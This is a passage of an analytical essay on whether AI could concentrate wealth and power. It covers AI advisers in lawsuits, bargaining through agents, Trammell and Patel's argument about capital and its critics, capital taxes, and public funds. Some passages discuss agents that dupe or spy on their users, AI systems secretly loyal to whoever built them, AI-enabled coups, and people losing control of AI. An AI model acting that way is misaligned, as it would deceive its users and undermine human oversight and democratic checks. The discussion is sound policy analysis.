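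Suppose the plaintiff's strength is 0.6 and the defendant's is 0.9. The plaintiff's chance of winning then always lies between 10 and 60 percent. With equal effort it is 35 percent, worth $3.5 million in the $10 million dispute. If doubling the quality of the plaintiff's advice works like doubling its effort, its chance rises to about 43 percent, and the upgrade is worth about $830,000, half what it was worth in the basic model. The correction may still be too mild, because Osório and Luppi require every side's strength to exceed one half, so even a hopeless claim could win half the time if its backer spent enough.

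Hirshleifer and Osborne (2001), in *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle*, consider two goals: making the plaintiff's success match the defendant's true fault, and keeping the total cost of litigation down. They conclude that both depend on how much effort counts compared with the merits. Simple claims under settled law do well on both, because once a competent adviser has found the right form, the deadline and the relevant documents, a brilliant one can add little.

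Extra attempts stay useful for longer where nobody yet knows the best move, as in a novel legal theory, a takeover defence or a campaign on a new issue. Sharp and colleagues cite research in which adding more agents improved performance most on harder tasks. A simple calculation suggests why. If each attempt has a 30 percent chance of finding a winning argument, ten independent attempts will find one 97 percent of the time, and the next thousand are nearly useless. If each has a 0.1 percent chance, a thousand attempts will find one about 63 percent of the time. The calculation assumes that the attempts really differ and that someone can recognise the winning argument among a thousand drafts.

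At the illustrative price of $6.25 an hour used earlier, a thousand one-hour attempts would cost $6,250. Either company in a $10 million dispute could easily afford this. It would not make sense for Laura Mack, who owed less than that in rent, to spend so much, but a landlord with four hundred similar cases could use the resulting argument in all of them for about $16 each. Price is therefore a barrier mostly in small disputes, especially for people whose opponents have many similar cases.

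AI could also change how decisive advice is. Skaperdas and Vaidya find that spending more only improves a side's odds when neither side can be sure of a court's initial leanings, but when both know those leanings exactly, the side that spends more wins for certain. If AI systems learn to predict individual judges much better than lawyers can, a small lead in advice might matter more than it does now. A judge who asks her own questions would reduce this effect, because the outcome would depend less on what each side's adviser thought to raise.

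### Krier's argument for bargaining through agents

All of this assumes that both sides take part, but many disputes never start because the people on one side are too scattered to organise. Seb Krier argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that AI agents could change this. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. It builds on the economist Ronald Coase's idea that people could settle conflicts such as pollution by private deals if bargaining were cheap. In practice, finding everyone affected, negotiating with them and enforcing the result is expensive. Economists call these expenses transaction costs, and they fall hardest on large groups in which each member has little at stake.

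Krier imagines a factory that wants to increase its emissions near 10,000 residents. The residents' agents form a coalition almost instantly and name a collective price for accepting the pollution. He calls this a "digital union" that would counterbalance concentrated wealth. The premise that agents will greatly reduce the costs of bargaining is fairly common. In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2026) expect transaction costs to fall dramatically, with outcomes that depend on whether agents work within one platform or across several. Obadia (2026) bases a research programme at the British agency ARIA on the claim that AI is already collapsing these costs.

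Suppose the emissions would cost each of 10,000 residents $300, or $3 million in total, and earn the factory $2 million. The factory ought not to emit, since the harm exceeds the gain. But no resident would pay a lawyer $5,000 to avoid a $300 loss, so without agents the factory goes ahead. With agents, even if the law lets the factory pollute, the residents could pay it between $2 million and $3 million to stop, and both sides would gain. If they split the gain evenly, the price would be $2.5 million, or $250 per resident, which leaves each $50 better off than if the factory polluted.

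### When the factory has better agents

Now suppose that the factory's agent is twice as effective and wins two-thirds of the $1 million surplus instead of half. The price rises to about $2.67 million, and each resident gains $33 instead of $50. The residents get a smaller share but are still better off than with no deal. They can also refuse a bad deal, unlike a tenant in a lawsuit, who cannot refuse to be evicted. When both sides can refuse, cheap bargaining can help the weaker side even if its agents remain worse.

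The coalition could also buy better advice. If each resident contributed $10, the group would have $100,000, enough for 16,000 agent-hours at the earlier price. Krier remarks that a billionaire's phone is no more powerful than anyone else's, but a billionaire can run a thousand agents at once. Pooling money addresses that problem better than giving everyone an equally powerful phone.

The default right matters much more to the residents than the factory's better agent does. If they have a right to clean air, the factory cannot afford their price, and they pay nothing. If the factory has a right to pollute, they pay $2.5 million even with agents as good as its own. The right is worth fifteen times the $167,000 that the factory gains from its better agent. Krier accepts that bargaining doesn't settle who starts with which right, and that this starting point decides who ends up richer. He would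 leave it to existing law and democratic politics, though he concedes that political systems are slow and captured. But the Tullock model applies to courts and legislatures, so the factory would do best to use its strongest advisers there, before any bargaining begins.

Poverty also weakens the residents' position. In Krier's example, a poor farmer sells pollution rights cheaply because he needs cash now. To keep poverty from skewing some decisions, Krier would have agents settle commercial questions by willingness to pay, but would give everyone an equal vote on matters such as the character of a neighbourhood.

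The weaker side is sure to gain only if its agent understands the offer and is loyal. In comments that the Cosmos Institute published with the essay, one reader worries that a more powerful agent could dupe the payment system, and that AI agents may differ in intelligence much more than people do. Another points out that suppliers often have no interest in using computing power to bargain with customers, even if they might lose a whole coalition of them to a competitor. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) argue for agents that act only for their users, because an agent loyal to a platform could spy on the person it is supposed to help. Krier expects competition to drive out disloyal agents, but this would work better against agents that visibly overpay than against those that accept slightly worse deals without their users noticing.

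The powerful can coordinate more easily too. Sharp and colleagues note that pricing algorithms could learn to keep prices above competitive levels without any explicit agreement. Still, the owners of three factories could always meet to negotiate, while 10,000 residents could not, so the fall in transaction costs should help dispersed groups more, provided that their members pay their share. Each resident's agent may have an incentive to understate what clean air is worth to her so that her neighbours pay instead. Krier's proposed bargaining club deals mainly with the opposite problem, in which members demand too much when the group is selling.

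### Guaranteed baseline agents

Krier's main answer to unequal agents is to guarantee everyone a basic one, much as public defenders represent people who cannot afford a lawyer. Governments could run the service, or give people vouchers or computing credits to spend with a provider of their choice. He would generously subsidise uses such as democratic decisions and healthcare choices, but not arguments over garage parking. Sharp and colleagues discuss a related idea, universal basic agency, under which every citizen is owed an adequate agent as a matter of justice, even if others have better or more agents.

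The case for giving people a baseline agent is strongest where they now have none. If a tenant on her own is a tenth as effective as her landlord's system, she wins about 9 percent of contested cases at equal effort and r = 1. A baseline agent half as good as the landlord's raises her win rate to 33 percent. If the landlord's system then doubles in quality and hers stays the same, her win rate falls to 20 percent.

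Krier expects the cost of basic agents to approach zero as the technology becomes a commodity. That seems right for an agent of fixed quality, which is enough for filling in a benefits form. But in a contest, a guaranteed agent has to keep up with the agents opponents use to be useful. A government could do this cheaply by running the best open-weight model on public computers and replacing it every few months, which would keep the guaranteed agent close to the frontier for as long as open-weight models stay close. The government would still have to pay for the legal databases and filing systems that make a model useful in court.

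Sharp and colleagues warn that a single provider of the service could lock users in and weaken competition. A tenant would also be in an awkward position if she had to depend on a government-run agent in a dispute with a public housing authority. Vouchers avoid both problems, but the quality of her agent then depends on how well she chooses.

### Matching agents of similar capability

Another response is to let agents prove how capable they are, so that each deals only with others of similar capability. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* lists such credentials alongside baseline services as possible remedies and warns that a solution is unlikely to come easily. Matching is appealing because it sets a equal to b in the formula, which restores even odds whatever the value of r.

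Matching agents of similar strength could work in a market with many buyers and sellers. Someone selling a used car through a weaker agent could decline offers from stronger ones and still find a buyer. But a tenant facing eviction has only one landlord, and if her agent isn't allowed to deal with his, nobody negotiates for her. If weaker agents could trade only with each other, their users might also lose access to the largest shops and employers, whose agents would probably be among the strongest.

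Capability is also hard to certify. A company could plan its strategy using a thousand parallel attempts by a frontier model, then send a weaker, properly certified agent to negotiate. The tenant would still face the stronger system's plan, even though the credential was accurate. A credential would have to cover preparation, data and the number of agents as well as the model that negotiates, and most companies would resist that much inspection.

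A stronger party has little reason to volunteer for matching, so someone has to make it worthwhile. Coalitions of customers could refuse to deal with uncertified agents. A court has more power because it controls the procedure. In small claims, it could offer both sides the same system and decide the case only on what they submit through it. A landlord could still prepare with another system. The shared system would help most in simple disputes, where better advice can add little to a competent submission.

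## How ownership of AI could concentrate wealth

Step 3 of the claim is that winnings compound into larger fortunes, because a landlord who wins more disputes has more to spend on the next one. But fortunes could also compound without any contests. Stanford economist Philip Trammell and podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025) that once AI and robots can replace workers, almost everything will eventually belong to whoever was richest at that point, or to their heirs, unless governments redistribute it.

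Trammell and Patel's argument builds on *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) by the French economist Thomas Piketty. He argued that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns, until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts the process. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because accumulating capital used to lower the return on it. They expect AI to end that effect.

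### Capital that needs workers and capital that replaces them

Capital here means everything productive except labour, such as a barber's scissors or a data centre. A taxi company with ten drivers gains a lot from its tenth car and almost nothing from its twentieth. If taxi owners keep buying cars, each car earns less, while drivers become scarce and can ask for more pay. If the cars drive themselves, the twentieth can earn nearly as much as the tenth, as long as there are enough passengers.

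Economists often describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Output Y depends on capital K and labour L. The formula raises each input to the power ρ, takes a weighted average with weight α on capital, and raises the result to the power 1/ρ. The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1−ρ), measures how easily one input can replace the other. With an elasticity of 2, firms use about 20 percent more equipment per worker when wages rise 10 percent relative to the cost of equipment.

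The capital share in this economy is αK^ρ / [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]. Suppose α is 0.4 and each worker starts with $100,000 of capital and produces $100,000 a year. Now suppose capital per worker rises sixteenfold.

| Per worker | At the start | After the rise, ρ = 0.5 | After the rise, ρ = −1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output | $100,000 | $484,000 | $160,000 |
| Wage | $60,000 | $132,000 | $153,600 |
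| Owners' income from capital | $40,000 | $352,000 | $6,400 |
| Capital share | 40% | 73% | 4% |
| Return on capital | 40% | 22% | 0.4% |

Wages more than double in both cases. When ρ is −1 (an elasticity of 0.5), workers get more than the entire gain. Although the owners have added $1.5 million of capital per worker, their income falls by 84 percent because most of the machines have nobody to run them.

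When ρ is 0.5 (an elasticity of 2), the owners' income rises almost ninefold. The return on capital still falls as capital grows, but in this example it can never drop below 16 percent, so owners can keep getting richer by saving. Workers are better off than before but much worse off relative to the owners.

Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the American economy. They also point out that inventors have mostly tried to save labour, which makes sense if labour is the scarce input. This is good evidence that the need for labour limited capital's share of income in the past. But the studies date from 1961 to 2017, when nearly every machine needed people to run it, so they provide little evidence about machines that could run themselves.

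### From owners in general to a few families

A high capital share would make incomes very unequal only if some people owned much more capital than others. Economists usually measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put the US figure at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If everyone held the same mix of assets, the income figure would rise towards 0.75 as the capital share approached 100 percent.

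Trammell and Patel expect a worse result than that, because rich and poor people own different kinds of assets. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, mostly their homes, and an ordinary house adds nothing to automated production. Company shares, which would gain more, belong overwhelmingly to the rich. Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95, even if everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return. Their figure is illustrative. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

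Under full automation, families that saved more than others would pull further ahead. Today, a family that squanders its fortune can recover because its children can earn wages, and a founder who starts with little can overtake an heir. Neither would be possible once wages were a negligible part of income and new companies came from AI systems that somebody already owned. Rich families could also put their money in trusts that stop their descendants from spending it.

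The same reasoning applies between countries. Poor countries have often grown faster than rich ones by importing equipment for workers who were not yet very productive. If production no longer needs those workers, a country's income will depend mostly on how much capital it already has.

### Unequal returns

Suppose two families start with equal fortunes, and one earns 7 percent a year while the other earns 5 percent. After thirty years, the first family's fortune is 76 percent larger than the second's, and after a century it is 6.6 times as large.

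Trammell and Patel give two reasons why the richer family might be the one earning 7 percent. The main one is that some of the fastest-growing companies are private, so most people cannot buy their shares. Private companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. The usual explanation is that more of a company's value now lies in technology that outsiders find hard to assess. A large investor can pay experts to inspect it, but a small investor has to guess and so will offer less.

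They observed that an American with an ordinary retirement account could not invest directly in xAI, whereas the sultan of Oman could. That example is now partly out of date, because Anthropic and SpaceX, which absorbed xAI, have since listed their shares. But SpaceX was already worth more than a trillion dollars when it listed, and only its private investors had shared in that growth.

AI could also widen the gap in returns by giving the richest investors better advice. Suppose an AI adviser costs $1 million a year to run and adds one percentage point to returns. It would earn an extra $100 million a year for someone with $10 billion, but only $100,000 for someone with $10 million, who would lose money by hiring it. This advantage depends on smaller investors not pooling their money. Ten thousand people with $1 million each could hire the same adviser through a shared fund, and Trammell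 and Patel acknowledge that AI might make such pooling easier.

They also doubt that secret knowledge would give anyone a permanent lead. An established trading firm might at first get better advice than a newcomer from the same AI budget, but they expect the firm's knowledge to become outdated, so that in the long run everyone who spends the same amount would get equally good advice.

The growth of private companies has been measured, and Piketty found that larger American university endowments earned higher returns. The claim that the best opportunities will stay private after full automation is a projection. The idea that AI advice will earn the rich an abnormal return (more than their risks would normally earn) is still conjecture.

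### Whether labour's share would fall to zero

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could greatly raise capital's share of income. But he argues that a share that levels off at 70 or 80 percent is very different from one that reaches 100 percent. Reaching 100 percent requires either that people have no advantage over machines in any task, or that capital grows without limit relative to labour.

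Unlimited growth requires returns that stay high enough to make saving worthwhile. Savers want perhaps 3 to 5 percent a year for waiting, plus enough to replace capital that wears out or becomes obsolete. Albrecht thinks advanced AI hardware could plausibly lose 30 percent of its value each year as better hardware replaces it. Investors would then need a return of at least 33 percent before depreciation. Faster AI progress makes existing machines obsolete sooner, so the progress that lets capital replace labour also makes capital more expensive to own.

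In the table's economy, when ρ is 0.5, the return on capital never falls below 16 percent. If capital loses 10 percent of its value a year and savers want 3 percent, they need only 13 percent, so they never stop accumulating and the capital share approaches 100 percent. If they need 33 percent, they stop when capital per worker has roughly doubled, and the capital share levels off at about 48 percent. The exact figures depend on the example's starting point, which gives workers less capital than workers have in a real rich economy.

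A good reply to Albrecht is that better machines make old ones obsolete, but they can also earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel argue that in a fully automated economy, each improvement could permanently raise the growth rate. Nobody knows whether returns would rise faster than the cost of obsolescence. Albrecht's ceiling also limits how much income goes to owners as a group, not how unequally they divide it. If owners received 70 percent of all income and a few families held most of the capital, that would be enough for step 3.

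### Property rights and owners who are not human

In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises and calls the inference "basic math". He objects to premises that they mostly leave unstated. The conclusion requires people to remain the main owners of capital and keep control of their investments, even though AI systems could outthink them. It also requires the law to protect property indefinitely, even when one person owns an enormous share of the world. He would expect AI systems to end up with nearly all property if the law allowed them to own it.

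The technology analyst Ben Thompson, whom Mowshowitz quotes, finds it odd that AI would become so capable while people still controlled it under 2025 property laws. He thinks people would more likely lose control of such AI. If they kept control, he would expect ideas about property to change considerably as wealth became abundant.

These objections are strongest against predictions about the 22nd century. A fortune can grow a great deal in thirty years, so step 3 needs property rights to last only for decades. But a shorter period leaves less time for full automation to arrive, and without it the brake on accumulation might still work. The change Thompson expects could also be heavy taxes on large fortunes, which would be the remedy Trammell and Patel want rather than a reason to dismiss the problem.

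Mowshowitz also questions whether inequality would matter if everyone were rich. He would happily be a thousand times richer and stop ageing, even if other people owned galaxies. He takes more seriously the worry that enough wealth becomes power, which step 4 covers.

### Cheaper professional services

Atkinson (2026), in *No, AI Will Not Skyrocket Income Inequality*, rejects this prospect entirely. Writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, he responds to work including an earlier paper by Trammell and Anton Korinek. He argues that competition for customers limits AI companies' profits, and that the car makers, hotels and insurers that buy AI will keep much of the benefit.

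He is probably right that AI developers will not collect most of the gains. Trammell and Patel make a similar point about railways, which mainly benefited people who bought and sold the goods they carried. But their argument concerns the owners of all productive capital. If a hotel chain uses cheap AI to replace its staff, its owners can gain even if the AI developer makes little profit. Competition between hotels could then pass some of that gain to guests through lower prices.

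Atkinson also argues that replacing half of all highly paid professionals, such as lawyers and consultants, would reduce inequality, because there would be fewer high earners and everyone else would pay less for professional services. At the prices used earlier, a tenant could pay $12.50 for an AI agent's work instead of several hundred dollars for a lawyer's.

This would narrow the gap between professionals and other workers, but the gap between workers and owners could still grow. A lawyer who loses a $500,000 salary moves closer to her clients and further from a founder with $20 billion in shares. Atkinson attributes income inequality mainly to extreme earners such as hedge fund managers, and says that AI will not change this unless it automates stock trading. Trammell and Patel assume that AI will automate it. The money that now pays star fund managers would then presumably go to their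 clients, who are mostly rich already.

Atkinson also objects that however capable robots become, they will not replace plumbers, nurses or kindergarten teachers. If he is right, labour stays scarce in part of the economy, and that scarcity still limits the accumulation of capital. Trammell and Patel agree that workers' share of income could rise in that case, because people would spend more of their growing incomes on what only people can provide.

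### What labour's share and economists' forecasts indicate

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), American workers' share of output in the nonfarm business sector was already at a record low of 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, in a series that began in 1947. Real hourly pay rose by 1.0 percent over the previous year, while productivity, or output per hour, rose by 2.1 percent. Earlier reports put the second-quarter share at 52.8 or 52.9 percent, but the Bureau has since revised its data.

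This fits the argument for step 3 but is weak evidence for it, because most of the fall has other explanations. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) attributes the decline of recent decades to weaker unions and the movement of manufacturing overseas, among other causes. The economist Gregory Daco, interviewed in Roytburg's *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’* (2026), says the productivity gains behind the latest fall largely predate the AI boom and came from a decade of ordinary automation, cost-cutting and capital spending. He notes that a few companies captured the early gains from computing in the 1990s before cheaper software spread them and wages rose, but he sees no guarantee that AI will repeat this pattern.

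Economists expect wealth to become more concentrated, though far less than Trammell and Patel fear. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI experts, successful forecasters and members of the public about growth, work and wealth in the United States. Trammell co-wrote the paper. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, published under the same title, the survey included 69 economists and took place between October 2025 and February 2026.

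HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* (2026) reports economists' median forecast that the richest tenth of U.S. households will hold 75 percent of the country's wealth by 2050, up from 71.2 percent today. If AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the economists expect that share to reach 75 percent by 2030 and 80 percent by 2050. The average economist gave this scenario a 14 percent chance.

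If the richest tenth's share of wealth rose from 71.2 to 80 percent, their average wealth would go from about 22 times everyone else's average to 36 times. That change would be large but not unprecedented, since the United States last had such a distribution in 1939. The forecasts also leave out how wealth is distributed within the richest tenth. A doctor and the founder of an AI company may both belong to that group, and its share could stay the same while wealth moved from the doctor to the founder.

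The survey only partly tests step 3. Its fast scenario describes what AI could do by 2030, and respondents could assume that regulation or slow adoption would delay its use, whereas Trammell and Patel assume complete automation and abundant capital. The economists were also very unsure of the consequences. Their 80 percent intervals for annual growth in 2050 ran from 1 to 7 percent in the fast scenario. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long run mainly because they had different views of how highly capable AI would affect the economy, rather than of how soon it would arrive.

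In *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, Barr (2026), a governor of the US Federal Reserve, thinks it is impossible to predict whether AI will widen or narrow inequality. He describes one future in which AI becomes a cheap commodity and small businesses can use the best systems. In another, the leading developers use AI to improve AI and get further ahead of everyone else, and the returns go mainly to their owners. He puts the richest tenth's current share of wealth at 59 percent. That figure comes from a different data series than the economists' forecasts, so subtracting it from them would greatly exaggerate the rise the economists expect.

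### Who pays a tax on capital

Trammell and Patel's main remedy is a high, progressive and preferably global tax on capital. Albrecht replies that workers would end up paying it. If savers insist on a certain return after tax, they will invest less until returns before tax rise enough to compensate them. Workers then have less equipment, so their wages fall. Global coordination would stop owners from moving their capital abroad, but they could still spend it instead of saving.

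The table uses the earlier economy, with ρ at 0.5 and $1.6 million of capital per worker, and assumes that the government taxes owners' income at 20 percent and gives all the revenue to workers. It ignores depreciation and compares two extreme responses by savers.

| Per worker | No tax | Savers insist on 22% after tax | Savers keep all their capital |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capital | $1.6 million | $436,000 | $1.6 million |
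| Wage | $132,000 | $86,000 | $132,000 |
| Payment from the tax | $0 | $24,000 | $70,000 |
| Worker's total income | $132,000 | $110,000 | $202,000 |
| Owners' income after tax | $352,000 | $96,000 | $282,000 |

If savers insist on their old return, workers are worse off, as Albrecht argues, even though they receive every dollar of the tax. Inequality still falls sharply, because owners lose far more than workers do. If savers keep all their capital, workers gain about $70,000 each. Real savers would probably respond somewhere in between, and the capital stock could take decades to shrink.

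Albrecht's objection also matters less as labour's share of income approaches zero, because there are hardly any wages left for the tax to reduce. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that the tax would then slow growth more than a capital tax does today, since growth would depend on saving, but they would accept this to limit inequality. They most favour taxing large inheritances, which should discourage saving less because about half of what people leave is money they had saved for their own use and did not live to spend.

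The tax rates would have to rise with wealth. A flat 30 percent tax on investment income would cut returns of 5 and 7 percent to 3.5 and 4.9 percent. If two fortunes started out equal, the faster-growing one would still be about 50 percent larger after thirty years, compared with 76 percent without the tax. Some economists prefer a flat tax on consumption, with the proceeds shared equally, because it does not discourage saving. In an addition to their essay, Trammell and Patel concede this advantage but argue that ownership of capital would still become completely concentrated in the long run.

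A country acting alone would find it hard to collect a heavy capital tax. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and one raises its tax. If returns are 5 percent a year and he puts all new investment in the other country, it takes about a decade to have twice as much there as in the taxing country. At 100 percent, it takes less than a year. Automated factories could also move more easily, because they would not need skilled workers nearby. Today, large countries can punish tax havens, as the United States did in 2010 when it threatened foreign banks with a 30 percent tax on payments. In an automated economy, a haven might attract so much capital that it outgrew the countries trying to punish it.

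How large the tax must be depends on its purpose. Mowshowitz argues that in a sufficiently rich world, a very small tax could support everyone without capital. In the example economy, a 5 percent tax on owners' income would raise $17,600 per worker if the owners kept their capital. That would prevent poverty but barely slow the growth of the largest fortunes. Limiting the power that comes with those fortunes would require a much heavier tax.

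Economists have not broadly backed either approach. The survey asked about six policies, but not about a general tax on capital. Retraining was the most popular, favoured by 71.8 percent of economists. Only 37.4 percent supported a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, and 45.9 percent opposed a tax on computing power. Retraining makes sense if people still have useful work to move into, but it would help little in the world that Trammell and Patel describe.

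### Public stakes and windfall commitments

Governments could also spread ownership from the start. Trammell and Patel suggest making it easier for small investors to pool their money and for fast-growing companies to list their shares. These measures would help people with savings, but about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. A public fund that owned shares on everyone's behalf would reach them too.

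Alaska has run such a fund since 1976. The state constitution requires at least a quarter of certain oil and mineral revenues to go into the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests them around the world and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of similar states and found no clear effect on total employment, though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. A regular payment of this size does not seem to make people stop working, but it is too small to show what would happen if the payments replaced wages.

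The Alaska Permanent Fund's capital has been safer than its dividend. Spending the capital would require a constitutional amendment, but the legislature sets the dividend each year and also uses the fund's earnings to pay for public services. Residents received $3,284 each in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. A national AI fund would face the same pressure to spend its earnings on public services, especially if falling wages reduced income tax revenue.

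The size of the fund would be a bigger problem. Alaska's fund holds roughly $80 billion for about 740,000 people, or more than $100,000 each. A national fund that paid out 5 percent of its value each year would need about $6.8 trillion to give every American $1,000 a year. That is well above the combined value investors put on OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX in their 2026 share sales, so small stakes in these companies would pay people almost nothing today.

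A public fund that owns shares in AI companies is more useful as insurance. If the companies disappoint, the fund pays little, but wages have probably held up. If they dominate the economy, the shares become valuable when people most need the money. The government would also keep its share of the profits wherever a company moved its factories, which a national tax could not guarantee. But a fund that owned ordinary shares in Anthropic or SpaceX would not control either company, because the founders can outvote other shareholders. A government that relied on the dividends might also be reluctant to regulate the companies that paid them.

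Under a windfall commitment, a company promises in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues set out the idea in 2020 and suggested thresholds such as 1 percent of world output, which is now more than $1 trillion a year. No company has come close to earning that much, so the promise costs almost nothing to make. A company whose profits did reach the threshold would be rich enough to hire the best lawyers, human or AI, to get out of the commitment.

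OpenAI has already replaced one commitment to share windfall profits. In 2019 it capped its investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the earliest ones, and promised anything above the caps to its nonprofit. In its 2025 reorganisation it abandoned the caps and instead gave the nonprofit an ordinary equity stake of about 26 percent. The nonprofit may benefit, since it no longer has to wait for investors to reach their caps. But it would receive less than it would have under the caps if profits became so large that most of them exceeded those limits, which is the outcome a windfall commitment is meant for.

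## How private AI wealth could weaken public checks

Even a very rich landlord needs a court order to evict a tenant. Step 4 of the claim is that the largest AI fortunes would weaken checks like this one. Unequal wealth alone does not show that they would. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, anyone who predicts that concentrated influence will permanently disempower people has to explain why the available means of correction would fail.

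In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs set three conditions for such concentration. AI must let a small group acquire power, the group must use that power to disempower most people, and the arrangement must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. The first three steps of the claim are mostly about acquiring power. A founder who spends $20 billion on personal luxuries has acquired power but has not used it to disempower anyone.

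80,000 Hours describes three routes from control of AI to control of politics:

- People could use AI to seize existing institutions, such as a government or a leading company.
- They could become so rich that they can easily influence those institutions or bypass them.
- They could make it harder for everyone else to understand what is happening and act together.

The routes can reinforce each other, because a fortune helps buy influence over what people read, and a badly informed public is less likely to notice the fortune growing. The experts 80,000 Hours consulted disagree about which route matters most. There are four arguments for why AI would weaken public checks through these routes more than earlier technologies did.

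### Workers who can refuse

The first argument concerns the people whose cooperation the powerful now need:

1. Large undertakings, including governing a country, take the work of many people.
2. Those people can refuse, resign, strike or talk to a journalist.
3. AI systems could do the same work and would obey whoever directs them.
4. So whoever directs enough AI systems could do things that a human workforce would have refused to do.

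80,000 Hours notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. Employees can also act as a check in much smaller organisations. Suppose a property company secretly plans to evict every tenant who has complained about repairs, which would be illegal in many places. If fifty employees have to know about the plan and each has a 5 percent chance of exposing it, there is a 92 percent chance that at least one will. If AI agents do most of the work and only five employees know, the chance falls to 23 percent.

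This calculation assumes that employees act independently. In practice, fear of dismissal can keep all fifty quiet, so the human check was always less than 92 percent reliable. AI agents also leave detailed records, which a court could order the company to hand over, but only if someone already suspects the company.

The same reasoning is more worrying for police and soldiers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains that a government can't antagonise its security forces too much, or the part of the population they come from, because they might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual officers can also refuse orders, and officials use their own judgement in applying the law.

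Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, argues that even dictators depend on other people's cooperation and that sufficiently advanced AI could end this dependence. The paper considers systems that surpass the best human experts in the relevant fields, far beyond what existed when it was published. It identifies three dangers: AI workers openly loyal to an institution's leader, AI systems secretly loyal to whoever had them built, and exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities. Any of these could matter even in an established democracy, where coups have been very rare.

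The weakest premise is that AI systems would obey. Developers can train a model to refuse some requests, and an AI official that never breaks the law might be a better check than a human official who depends on a salary. Forethought does not expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal to leaders by default, but it worries that leaders will push for loyalty and may get it, particularly when a military emergency makes people impatient with safeguards. The outcome then depends on who decides what the systems will refuse, and that group may be much smaller than the workforce the systems replace.

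It is also unclear when AI could replace so many people. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50 percent chance that AI could automate all human tasks by 2047. When they were asked about all human occupations instead, the date was 2116. The 69-year gap between answers to such similar questions suggests that neither is very reliable. The argument doesn't depend on complete automation, though, because an employer can start by replacing the employees most likely to object.

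### Governments that no longer need workers' taxes

Drago and Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) takes its name from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have poorer citizens and worse government than their resources would suggest. The argument runs as follows:

1. Governments invest in citizens because productive citizens pay more tax, and because citizens can remove their rulers.
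2. If AI replaces most human labour, tax revenue will come from companies that own or use AI.
3. AI will also help governments to withstand strikes and revolts.
4. So governments will have less reason to serve their citizens.

Suppose a school costs $100 million and raises its pupils' lifetime tax payments by $150 million. The government gains $50 million by building it, even if ministers do not care about children. If AI halves what education adds to the pupils' earnings, the extra tax falls to about $75 million and the government would lose about $25 million. Parents may want the school as much as before, but the government no longer has a financial reason to build it.

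Rentier states, which live mainly on income from natural resources, are the closest thing to a test of how rulers behave when their income doesn't depend on citizens. Drago and Laine compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, using research by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries received a little over $8,000 per person a year from resources between 1995 and 2014, and both had been very poor under autocrats who took power in the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Such income therefore leaves rulers free to neglect citizens but does not force them to.

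Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference largely to rulers' fear of revolt. Rulers who faced a credible threat of one, as in Oman, built welfare states to prevent it. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people from an AI-funded autocracy, because surveillance and autonomous weapons could make revolts easier to detect and defeat.

The evidence is more reassuring for democracies. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway was a stable democracy with a competent civil service long before it found oil. It now gets about 30 percent of its state revenue from oil and has saved more than $300,000 per person in its national fund. Most leading AI developers are based in the United States, which is also an old democracy, so Norway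 may be a better guide than Equatorial Guinea to the political effects of AI wealth there.

Norway shows that a democracy can survive a large income from oil. But it gets about 70 percent of its revenue from other sources, and its oil industry, army and civil service all need people, so it doesn't show that a democracy can survive when it needs almost nobody's labour. Drago and Laine add that oil eventually runs out, which gives rulers a reason to educate people for other work, whereas AI keeps improving.

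Rich democracies spend heavily on retired people, whose labour earns the treasury little, because retired people vote and everyone else expects to retire. This is a counterexample to the strongest version of the argument. If voting is enough to protect pensioners, it could protect everyone whom AI has put out of work. But today's pensioners have the support of working people, who would back them at the polls and could strike on their behalf, and nobody knows how well voting would protect people without that support.

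Corporate taxes provided 11.5 percent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, according to Drago and Laine. They suggest watching for changes in governments' sources of revenue, because a government that depends mostly on taxes from AI companies would resemble Saudi Arabia, where oil provides about 75 percent of revenue.

### Gradual disempowerment

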